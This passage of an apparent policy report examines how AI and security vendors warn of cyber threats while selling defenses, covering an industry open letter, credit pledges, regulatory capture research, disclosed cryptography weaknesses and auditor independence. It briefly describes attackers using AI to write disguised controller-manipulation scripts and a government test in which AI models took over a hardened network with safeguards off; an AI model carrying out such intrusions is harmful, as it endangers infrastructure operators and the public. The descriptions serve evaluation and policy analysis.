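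The outage was one event, and nobody knows how much damage Falcon had prevented over the years, so it does not show that EDR does more harm than good. Sending the update to a small group of computers first would have limited the outage, and CrowdStrike adopted that practice afterward. But a government that requires nearly every computer to run software with such deep access takes on the risk that one seller's mistake will stop many agencies at once. The 2021 memorandum left the choice of brand to each agency, which reduces that risk only if agencies choose different brands.

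### The case for EDR

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software probably reduces harm where it covers nearly every device and trained people respond to its alerts. Studies by a broker, a seller and independent researchers all support this, and EDR's technical advantage over older antivirus software is a good reason to expect it. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because none of these studies assigned EDR at random or came close to doing so.

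That uncertainty can affect whether the purchase is worthwhile. An agency with a 5 percent yearly chance of a $10 million break-in has an expected loss of $500,000 a year. If Marsh McLennan's ratio of 2.23 were entirely due to EDR, the software would remove 55 percent of that risk and be worth about $276,000 a year. If four-fifths of the difference came from the better habits of firms that buy EDR, the software would be worth about $55,000 a year. If the agency paid $150,000 a year for the software and an analyst's time, it would gain in the first case and lose in the second.

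Even when EDR fails to stop an attack, it leaves the kind of record that investigators lacked after the SolarWinds breach. Claims data hardly capture this benefit, but it is a sound reason for agencies with sensitive data to have EDR, and it does not depend on any seller's study.

The evidence does not support buying EDR first. Hardening and prompt patching have better support, though that evidence is also mostly correlational. In November 2021, a month after the EDR memorandum, CISA also started a public list of flaws that attackers were known to be using and ordered civilian agencies to fix them by set dates. Woods and Seymour consider that list a model for security policy because it helps administrators decide what to fix first without requiring anyone to buy a particular product.

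## AI companies that warn of a threat and sell the defense, 2023 to 2026

In 2026 some of the most urgent warnings about AI-enabled attacks came from companies that were building the most capable AI models and also selling defenses. On August 27 more than 100 organizations signed *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It begins "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses." Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also signed.

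No government had to act on the letter, but an official who did would be buying in a hurry, on advice from companies that sell much of what they recommended.

### What the signers asked for

The signers predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months. They attributed much of the danger to long-neglected problems, such as unpatched software, weak logins and staff accounts with more access than they need. They then listed what four groups should do, the last being the frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models.

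| Group | Main requests | What signers sell for this |
|---|---|---|
| Every organization | Fix the worst weaknesses, limit access, replace unsafe systems, use cheap AI models for most checks and the strongest for the hardest | AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google), login security (Okta, Microsoft) |
| Security and technology companies | Test products against the strongest AI models, build AI into them, help infrastructure operators install them, share intelligence | Security products (CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet) |
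| Governments | Coordinate defense, fund it for services that can't afford it, widen access to restricted AI models, impose costs on attackers | Restricted models (OpenAI, Anthropic), and the products above |
| Frontier AI companies | Provide model access, money, training and hands-on help, make AI agents traceable, invest in testing | Mostly a cost to them, though access can win customers |

Some of these requests earn the signers nothing, since a hospital can, for example, remove unneeded administrator rights from staff accounts without buying anything. Others would steer customers to the signers' own products. The signers asked governments to "expedite the expansion of trusted access programs", and OpenAI had launched a program called Trusted Access for Cyber four months earlier. They also wanted hospitals and water utilities to get defensive AI "through trusted security providers and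 partners", which describes many of the companies that signed.

### Who signed and what they sell

Most of the security vendors that signed the warning already sold AI security products, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026). But Capital One, Citigroup, Mastercard and Visa also signed, and because they mainly buy protection, their signatures are better evidence of the threat than a vendor's, much as insurers' refusal to cover Year 2000 failures was. They are weaker evidence for any particular remedy, because a bank can agree that the threat is serious without having checked each requested remedy.

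The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, also signed. It runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps state and local governments defend their networks. A week later OpenAI announced a pilot project with that center. An official looking for a signer with no ties to the sellers would have to exclude the nonprofit, though nothing suggests that it signed in order to get the project.

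OpenAI controls who can use its strongest hacking models. Its April program set up tiers of access based on how much the company trusts the user, and came with $10 million in credits (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names*). OpenAI later grouped its offerings under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue supports ordinary defensive work with the company's general models, and Daybreak Red gives approved organizations specialized models for more sensitive work.

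Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had already found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, according to the company's *Project Glasswing*. The same month, Anthropic opened a paid code-scanning product to its business customers. In *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026), it warned that the next generation of models would be particularly good at exploiting flaws and advised organizations to act now.

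The security companies also build these models into their own products. Anthropic listed CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks among the firms doing so with its model, and Deloitte and PwC among the consultancies that help customers install the resulting products. OpenAI invites security companies to combine its models with their "products, expertise, and customer relationships".

These partnerships weaken second opinions, the usual protection against a biased seller. Suppose a state government asks its security vendor whether the state needs OpenAI's models. If the vendor has just released a product built on those models, it earns more by saying yes. The state could ask a consultancy instead, but several of the large ones are paid to install the same tools.

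### What they pledged

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) pointed out that the letter contained no commitments, deadlines or specific investments. A week later, OpenAI, one of the signers, published *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), which promised $1 billion in subsidized access, training and technical help for water utilities, grid operators, local governments, community banks and others with small security budgets. The company wanted them to use it within six months. The announcement repeated the letter's prediction about the coming months word for word, making the joint warning part of the introduction to OpenAI's own products.

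Anthropic made its main pledge in April, committing up to $100 million in usage credits for Glasswing and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software, the free code that many other programs rely on. In October it added free scans for open-source projects and a program that sends engineers to operators of power, water and transport systems (Anthropic, 2026). Eleven companies joined, including CrowdStrike, Hitachi and PwC, according to *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026).

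Credits are worth less than cash to most recipients, and they cost the giver less. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. A scan that read 200 million tokens of a utility's code and wrote 20 million would use up

200 × $25 + 20 × $125 = $7,500

of credit. Anthropic would give up only the cost of the computing, unless the utility would otherwise have paid for the scan. The utility could not spend the $7,500 on anything else. A cash donation could pay a programmer to repair the flaws the scan found, but cash made up less than 4 percent of Anthropic's April pledge.

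If the utility comes to rely on a monthly scan, it will owe $90,000 a year once the credits run out. That may be money well spent, but the utility will have trouble judging if it chose the service because it was free and never priced the alternatives.

### Independent evidence of the threat

Nine days before the letter, five federal agencies with no security products to sell had confirmed part of the threat claim. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), from the National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency, describes attacks on programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and motors. Attackers were scanning the internet for exposed controllers and using AI to write scripts that could read and change the controllers' memory. They disguised the scripts as ordinary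 monitoring tools.

The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" such attacks required. They thought the attackers were probably still exploring and preparing to disrupt infrastructure later. The advisory supports the signers' claim that attackers were using AI, but it includes no count of attacks over time, so it can't confirm their forecast of how fast such attacks would spread.

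It gives less support to the signers' remedies. The agencies recommended seven steps:

1. List every controller.
2. Install the security patches.
3. Make sure no controller can be reached from the internet.
4. Restrict who can log in.
5. Monitor for unusual activity.
6. Turn off functions that nobody uses.
7. Ask Siemens, the manufacturer, for advice on each model.

None of the steps requires an AI model. For the third, the agencies told operators to block one network port at the firewall, which takes a technician's time. Only the fifth clearly calls for a specialized product. For that step, the agencies named three monitoring products as examples and said this was not an endorsement. Even so, a small utility that has never bought such a product is likely to start with those three.

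### Two numbers from CrowdStrike

Three weeks before the letter, CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) included a striking figure on the speed of attacks. The figure covers the exploitation CrowdStrike observed of flaws with a public proof of concept, which is code that shows how to exploit a flaw. In the first half of 2026, 88 percent of that exploitation came within 48 hours of the code's release.

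SiliconANGLE's article on the letter turned that figure into a much larger claim, that attackers had picked up 88 percent of newly public exploits within 48 hours. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 proofs of concept and attackers use 50 of them, 44 within two days. Those 44 are 88 percent of the exploits that attackers used, but only 4.4 percent of all the published ones. An agency that believed the larger claim would treat nearly every new flaw as an emergency instead of trying to identify the 50 that mattered. CISA's free list of exploited flaws helps with that.

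Early activity can also be harmless. After a researcher published code to exploit a Linux flaw called CopyFail in April 2026, about 94 percent of the events CrowdStrike saw in the first 24 hours were tests. But within about 20 hours, CrowdStrike also caught hackers linked to Belarus using the code against a Ukrainian government body, so quick patching still matters.

The same report found that intrusions had grown by only about 4 percent over the year to June 2026, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. The two rates aren't directly comparable because CrowdStrike had begun to count automated attacks as well as manual ones, a change noted in SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). If CrowdStrike did not recount the previous year in the same way, manual intrusions grew by less than 4 percent. For example, if it counted 1,000 manual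 intrusions one year and 1,040 of both kinds the next, 60 of them automated, then manual intrusions fell to 980.

CrowdStrike said the plateau "does not indicate a drop in adversary intent" or in risk, and attributed the slower growth to attackers putting more effort into fewer, more complex campaigns. That could be true, but by this reasoning both a surge and a lull in attacks are reasons to buy protection. Officials similarly took the uneventful Year 2000 rollover as proof that their programs had worked.

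CrowdStrike deserves some credit for publishing the slower growth in its main report and acknowledging that fast exploitation predated the widespread use of frontier AI, since neither fact helps sell AI defenses. Its shorter web summary, CrowdStrike (2026), kept the second point but left out the 4 percent figure.

The two findings are compatible, because attackers may exploit each new flaw faster without breaking into many more organizations. The data end in June, so they can't refute a forecast made in late August about the months to come, but officials can use them as a baseline for checking it. If the signers were right, the growth rate in CrowdStrike's next report should be well above 4 percent, provided the company counts the same way.

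The report also shows how advice turns into a sales list. Two pages of recommendations come just before nine pages of CrowdStrike's products and services, and many of the recommendations have a match:

| Recommendation | CrowdStrike product or service |
|---|---|
| List all the AI tools in use | Shadow AI Visibility Service |
| Require logins that resist phishing | FalconID |
| Hunt for hidden intruders | Falcon Adversary OverWatch |
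| Rehearse the response to an attack | Tabletop Exercise |

All four are sensible, and an organization could do at least the first and last with its own staff. One copy of the report went out with a cover page from Carahsoft, which resells technology to government agencies. The page linked to CrowdStrike's products and to the contracts through which agencies can buy them.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

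The signers' main remedy was to put "cyber-capable AI in the hands of defenders". This works best where finding flaws is the slow part, but in factories and utilities the repair is often slower. John Gallagher, an executive at Viakoo, which sells security for industrial equipment, told SiliconANGLE that the pace of repair there was "glacial". Operators have to negotiate a time to shut equipment down, and a failed restart can be very expensive. Gallagher has his own products to sell, but Anthropic conceded something similar in October. It wrote that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Constantin's article quotes the phrase "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

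Suppose a water utility can safely install 20 fixes a year and already knows of 60 flaws. An AI scan that finds 300 more will help only if some of them are more dangerous than the 20 it was going to fix anyway. The utility might gain more protection from another technician, or from a spare pump that lets it shut one down for repairs. OpenAI also says the goal is to fix flaws faster, and its models can write and test a patch, but they can't schedule the shutdown.

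The letter's signers asked AI companies for "responsible model access" but did not ask them to delay or slow the release of more capable models. Gallagher said that a developer warning of disaster while shipping stronger models invites a cynical comparison with "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". The comparison is partly unfair, because an arsonist wants the fire and these companies plainly have other reasons to build AI. They can also reply that attackers would turn to models from elsewhere. But a government should weigh slower releases for itself, since the companies that drew up the list of remedies would lose the most from them.

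The product claim, that a particular company's tool will protect a particular buyer, had the least public evidence behind it. Anthropic's announcement of its code scanner included five endorsements from customers' security staff but no comparison with rival scanners. On OpenAI's partner page, an executive at Akamai, an internet services company, praised a model's "early capabilities" and said Akamai was excited to evaluate how it might use the model. An endorsement given before the evaluation is finished is weak evidence of how well the model works.

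### Evaluation services, licenses and Chinese models

Some companies sell advice on AI safety. CrowdStrike, for instance, sells tests that attack a customer's AI systems, assessments of gaps in how the customer manages those systems, and software that monitors what employees and AI agents do. One service scans a customer's code with frontier AI models, ranks the flaws by danger and fixes them through another CrowdStrike product.

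Services that test and repair AI systems are credence goods. A buyer can't tell whether a system that passed a test is safe or the test was weak, or how many of the problems on a long list matter. A company that both inspects and repairs has a motive to sell unnecessary repairs, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer described for doctors and mechanics. An agency can reduce that motive by hiring one company to test and barring it from selling repairs.

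Companies have also proposed rules that would affect their rivals. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. Critics said this would protect the leading companies, as Stigler's theory would predict. If a license cost $5 million a year in testing and paperwork, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. Altman proposed to exempt smaller companies and open-source projects, which would remove much of that burden until a start-up grew large enough to compete.

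In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, he would also have had to show that Anthropic had moved policy away from the public interest.

In 2026 Congress turned its attention to Chinese AI developers, which compete with all the leading American companies. The Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In April the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, began investigating American companies that used these models, starting with Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security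 Risks* (2026). In a July letter to the delivery company DoorDash, the chairs acknowledged that such models could offer "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization", according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

Lawmakers worried that low-priced Chinese models came with security and geopolitical risks. They considered new restrictions on those models and incentives for American ones.

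Here too, the threat, remedy and product claims should be judged separately. The threat claim, that a Chinese model could carry hidden flaws or behave in ways that serve Beijing, is plausible and hard to rule out by testing. Data theft is a smaller worry than many people assume, because a company that runs the model on its own servers need not send any data to China. As for the remedy, a ban would make sense for a power station, but a company that uses the model to sort restaurant reviews might only need to keep it away from sensitive systems. The product claim, that an American model would be safer, would also need testing.

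OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all gain from a ban on Chinese open models, since it would remove a cheap alternative to their paid models. OpenAI asked for something close to a ban in March 2025, when it described the Chinese developer DeepSeek as state-controlled and urged the US government to consider restrictions. Incentives for American open models would help the three companies less, because those models would also compete with them on price.

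Buyers such as DoorDash hardly treat this as a choice between countries. DoorDash's chief security officer endorsed Anthropic's code scanner in April, and the committees questioned the company about Chinese AI in July.

### Near-free AI for federal agencies

In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the rest of the government, announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic matched the price and extended its offer to Congress and the courts. Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency through 2026. In September, Microsoft made its Copilot assistant free for up to a year to agencies with the G5 license, which many had bought after Microsoft's earlier free offer of security tools.

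These prices don't reflect cost. At a business price of, say, $25 a month per user, an agency with 10,000 employees would pay $3 million a year. An agency that pays a dollar instead has no reason to ask whether the tool is worth $3 million until it is charged the full price, and by then its staff may have rebuilt their work around it. A token price also makes the deal a purchase, so the old restrictions on gifts to the government may not apply.

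The lock-in risk is smaller than in the Microsoft case in one way, because rivals made their offers within weeks of each other. An agency could have taken ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together for $2.47 and compared them on the same tasks. Agencies that did so could use the results to decide what to renew, while those that took only the first offer had in effect chosen their supplier by which company announced first.

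The deals also matter for advice about AI risk. Even if no one asks for a favor, an agency that depends on a company's model for its daily work will find it harder to back a rule that might force the company to withdraw that model, and its staff will naturally turn to the company's engineers with questions about safety.

### Research on how AI companies influence policy

Researchers have begun to study this influence, though mostly without measuring its effects. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. They asked which outcomes in the United States would amount to regulatory capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. These are the channels the experts mentioned most often:

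| Channel | Experts who named it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that reaches officials | 9 |
| Deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The August letter is a clear attempt at agenda-setting. Vendor capture works mostly through information, a channel named by about half the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed. Their seventeen interviews record what informed people believed in 2024 but can't show how often a company changed a decision. The experts may also have named lobbying so often because it is the easiest channel to see. Wei and colleagues recommended that governments and civil society build their own technical expertise and find funding from outside the industry.

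In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Yew and Judge argue that companies can use protective technology to escape rules or reshape them. For example, federated learning trains a model on people's own devices so that the raw data never reaches the company. This protects privacy, but it may also take the company's work outside the scope of privacy law. Similarly, when companies design the tests for dangerous AI, regulators may come to rely on voluntary standards that the industry controls. Something like this happened earlier with airport body scanners, whose safety standard came from a committee that included their manufacturers.

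Yew and Judge reason from laws and technologies and do not measure how regulators behaved. They show that a company can gain from a safety test, which is a good reason to have someone else check it, but they don't show that the test is useless.

### Companies that play down risks

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. A company that pushes for weak rules can also do the opposite and exaggerate a threat to sell a defense.

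While Altman was publicly calling for regulation, OpenAI had been lobbying the European Union for lighter treatment of its general-purpose models under the AI Act, TIME reported in June 2023. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Anthropic, after winning amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be "disastrous". His earlier proposal would have required much the same approval, though he may have had good reasons to change his mind after two years of competition with China.

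A vendor has a financial incentive to stress dangers that its customers can pay to reduce and to avoid stressing those that only the vendor can fix. In an older example, Microsoft was reluctant to fix its login software because it feared losing a Pentagon contract.

Officials can use this pattern to decide how much weight to give a company's statement. When a company warns that its own unreleased model is dangerous while regulators are deciding how strictly to treat it, the warning is fairly strong evidence because it goes against the company's interest. The same warning in a product announcement is weaker evidence, and so is a reassurance from a company trying to stop a bill.

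### The companies' case

AI companies know things that governments can't easily learn from other sources. Anthropic knew what Mythos Preview could do before anyone outside its partners had used the model. A developer can also see how hackers misuse its service, just as security companies see new attacks on their customers' networks. If these companies kept quiet until they had nothing to sell, the public would get warnings late or not at all.

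They have also made some choices that went against their commercial interests. In September, Anthropic still offered Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos, only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity rather than to every customer who wanted it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The limit probably reduced its revenue, although scarcity may add to a product's appeal and Anthropic was selling a less restricted model at the same time. The August letter advised organizations to use cheaper models for most of their checks. It also proposed judging progress partly by how quickly defenders contain attacks and whether fixes work, a harder standard than the coverage figures the US government had used for endpoint software.

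These points are good reasons to listen to the companies about the threat, and to take their help when a utility has no money, but they don't settle what a government should buy. The letter would lead to vendor capture if, for example, a government paid for defensive AI at every water utility because the signers had described the need that way, without first asking whether spending the money on technicians would do more good.

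## Checking the advice of AI companies

An official who gets a warning from an AI company can separately check its claims about the threat, the remedy and the product, usually with a different expert for each. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI reported weaknesses in cryptography, and outside experts judged some of those reports within days. That case shows how to check claims about a threat and a remedy. Checking a product raises the harder problem of who picks and pays the tester.

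### The threat: weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. A large enough quantum computer could break much of what the internet uses today, although nobody is known to have built one. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore issued replacements, called post-quantum standards. The security of two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depends on certain problems about lattices being hard to solve. Lattices are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions.

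On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published papers describing a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, found by an unreleased Claude model. The company had sent the results to several outside cryptographers two weeks earlier, and their panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the papers. The assessment explains that the attack is faster than older ones only on large enough problems. For example, with invented formulas, the older attack might take 2^(n/2) steps on a problem of size *n*, and the new one 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²).

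| Size *n* | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 steps | 2^1,280 steps |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 steps | 2^3,380 steps |

The new attack succeeds at the larger size but is infeasible at the smaller one. The US standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by using more blocks of that size. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations to break even the weakest versions of the standards. The panel used AI models to help with this estimate, but the margin is so wide that a modest error would not change the conclusion.

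The Record reported that a computer had checked the proofs, which settles whether the mathematics is right. Officials still needed cryptographers to judge whether anyone was in danger. CIRG concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards but will probably improve soon. On December 3 NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Because NIST has an interest in defending standards it issued, CIRG's agreement is stronger evidence than the agency's own statement. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also saw no threat to the new standards and told organizations to keep to their existing timetables. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic itself had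 said there was no real-world risk to today's security.

More worrying was a warning the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued the same week, on December 2, that AI companies had reported new discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. The agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It did not describe the discoveries, and outsiders could not tell whether it meant the lattice papers.

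*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, calling the discovery new and valid, and "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice work. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings had rattled markets by December 5. That day, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) saying that each had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. They added that the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

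The companies and governments have not named the algorithms or explained the methods, and the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery. Whitehouse would not say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

An outsider still has some reasons to believe the warning. The post-quantum standards are public, so neither company earns much when other people adopt them. Both are spending money to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. They are also rivals reporting separate discoveries, although they coordinated the announcement. Whitehouse's confirmation helps, but the NCSC heard about the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, so the confirmation may not be fully independent.

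The joint statement also cites a leading cryptographer's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She may be right, but this is a claim about AI policy, in which both companies have a great deal at stake. An official can accept that the weaknesses are real without accepting her claim.

CIRG asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack, and how much effort they had spent on each. Officials could make the same request. If a model fails to break system A after 1,000 hours and system B after one hour, system A deserves far more trust, but officials can't learn this from a company that publishes only its successful attacks.

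### What the British test of OpenAI's models measured

OpenAI rated two of its own models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, "Critical" for cyber risk. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, checked that rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). It ran the models against a simulated company network that its staff had hardened without planting a deliberate way in. Both models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

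The institute, which has no security products to sell, concluded that the result supported OpenAI's rating. But the test conditions favored the attacker, because the models ran with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The test is therefore good evidence that these models can break into a well-built network that nobody is defending. It is weaker evidence about a network whose staff respond to alerts, and it doesn't measure how many criminals will get hold of such a model with its safeguards off. Officials who want to know how many attacks to expect need counts of real attacks.

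### The remedy: who else recommends it

In the cryptography case, four groups gave advice on the same switch within a week, so an official can compare the companies' remedy with advice from people who would gain nothing from a sale.

| Who | Advice |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Everyone should take the steps the NSA has set out |
| NSA | The most sensitive US networks should speed up immediately |
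| NCSC | Move the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and do not treat that date as optional |
| CIRG | Continue the switch, at the highest security level each application can support, and combine methods based on different mathematics |

They agree on the remedy and differ mainly on how urgent it is. The agreement is a good sign for the remedy, and the difference shows that the right date depends on what an official is protecting. CIRG goes further than the companies. It recommends systems whose parts can be replaced quickly, in case someone breaks the new standards too, and wants NIST to approve more alternatives, even if they are less efficient.

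The NCSC's Whitehouse also said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. A firm selling "quantum readiness" would have little reason to mention this. In its guidance on the American advisory, the NCSC still called for urgent action, but it told organizations to plan around timelines it had already published. A small council may only need to keep its software up to date and ask its suppliers when they will move to post-quantum encryption.

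Few warnings attract a volunteer panel of cryptographers to check them. When none is available, the agency should pay for a second opinion itself. It should also bar the adviser from the work that follows, which is already the aim of the conflict-of-interest rules for federal contractors. An official skeptic of the kind Quiggin proposed after Y2K could provide second opinions permanently.

### The product: who picks and pays the tester

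The best evidence on how to pay testers comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) changed this for a random half of 473 plants over two years, in an experiment they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For the plants in the new system:

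- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent engineers went back and measured a random sample of the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. The plants then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest cut it most. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't cleanly show how much each change contributed.

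American reviews of cloud services are much more like Gujarat's old system. Since 2011 a federal program called FedRAMP has vetted the cloud services that agencies use, which now include many AI tools. ProPublica found that the company under review hires and pays the assessor.

| | Gujarat experiment | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the assessor | The researchers, at random | The company under review |
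| Who pays | A central fund, at a fixed fee | The company under review |
| Who checks the assessor | Engineers who repeat some measurements | A small federal office that reviews the documents |

FedRAMP knew about the problem and encouraged assessors to tell its staff privately what they would not write in reports their clients would see. According to a former reviewer, two firms Microsoft had hired to assess its government cloud, GCC High, used this channel in 2020 to admit that they couldn't get the information for a proper assessment. One of them, Kratos, denies this, stands by its recommendation and rejects the word "backchanneling". Microsoft said it had always cooperated. The agency that houses FedRAMP told ProPublica that the arrangement creates no inherent conflict for auditors who behave professionally.

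The review of Microsoft's GCC High lasted nearly five years. FedRAMP asked for diagrams showing where the system encrypts data as it travels, which reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied. Microsoft replied that no standard existed for such diagrams. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions. A new director restarted the review in 2024, and his team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved the product on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a warning to buyers.

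FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High largely because agencies were already using it. The rules let agencies install it during the review, and the Justice Department, which had done so in 2020, pressed for approval. By the end of the review, a refusal would have disrupted several departments. A different assessor could not have fixed that. A buyer has to finish testing a product while it can still reject it, and ProPublica draws the same lesson for the near-free AI tools that agencies began accepting in 2025.

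Letting sellers assess themselves is worse. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker 2024) cites a survey of 300 defense suppliers in which 70 percent claimed to meet the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules but only 13 percent met the minimum, so at least four in five of those claims were wrong. Schoemaker wants private auditors to test risky AI systems while the government keeps the final decision. He cited FedRAMP as an example of successful private auditing before ProPublica published its account of GCC High.

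A version of the Gujarat system would be simple to set up for AI products. Sellers would pay a fixed fee into a fund, the agency would choose a qualified laboratory at random, and another laboratory would repeat a few of the tests, which is enough to make cheating risky. If a laboratory falsifies five of its 20 reports, rechecking four at random will catch at least one false report 72 percent of the time.

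The comparison with factories has limits. An engineer can check a smoke reading by measuring again, but testers of AI systems often disagree about what to measure. There are also few qualified laboratories, and some will have the AI companies they test as customers. Choosing a tester by lottery would not help much if there were only three candidates and all of them wanted OpenAI's business.

### Why disclosure is not enough

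Governments often settle for asking advisers to declare their interests. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested the effect of such disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, using suggestions from advisers who could study the jar closely. On average, advisers suggested about $16 when they were paid for the accuracy of the guess, about $20 when they earned more for a higher guess and the guessers did not know it, and about $24 when the guessers did know it.

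The guessers trusted the advice less once they knew, but they did not discount it enough to cancel the extra exaggeration, and they ended up worse off. The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say, and that some may feel a warning has made bias fair.

Later work found that disclosure helps in some conditions. In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and they were more likely to turn it down if they would have to disclose it. So a disclosure rule may lead a university researcher to decline a company's consulting fee, but it will do little about OpenAI or CrowdStrike, which can't stop selling their products. Results from students guessing at coins also may not apply to procurement officials, who may have weeks to look for another opinion.

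Disclosure still helps policymakers choose whom to ask. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticizes a 2024 article in which 17 researchers called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI rules. Five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not list. The article's argument might still be right, but a policymaker who knew about those ties would probably have looked for another view.

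### Whose evidence companies cite

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI rules, and used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited.

Tran and colleagues found that, at equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, governments and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Wagner's theory of information capture might lead one to expect the opposite, with businesses overwhelming officials with technical material. Businesses cited mostly websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources about three times as often as the businesses did.

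Commenters of every kind cited their own work, and 38 of the 779 commenters in that part of the study accounted for 55 percent of these self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organizations, ten were businesses and nine were universities. An official who wants to know how narrow the evidence is should therefore check how often each organization cites itself, whatever its type. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet been peer reviewed.

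The study did not measure whether any comment changed a rule. Companies whose staff can brief officials directly also have less need to put their evidence in public comments, so light citation here doesn't show that industry has little influence.

### What evaluators are allowed to see

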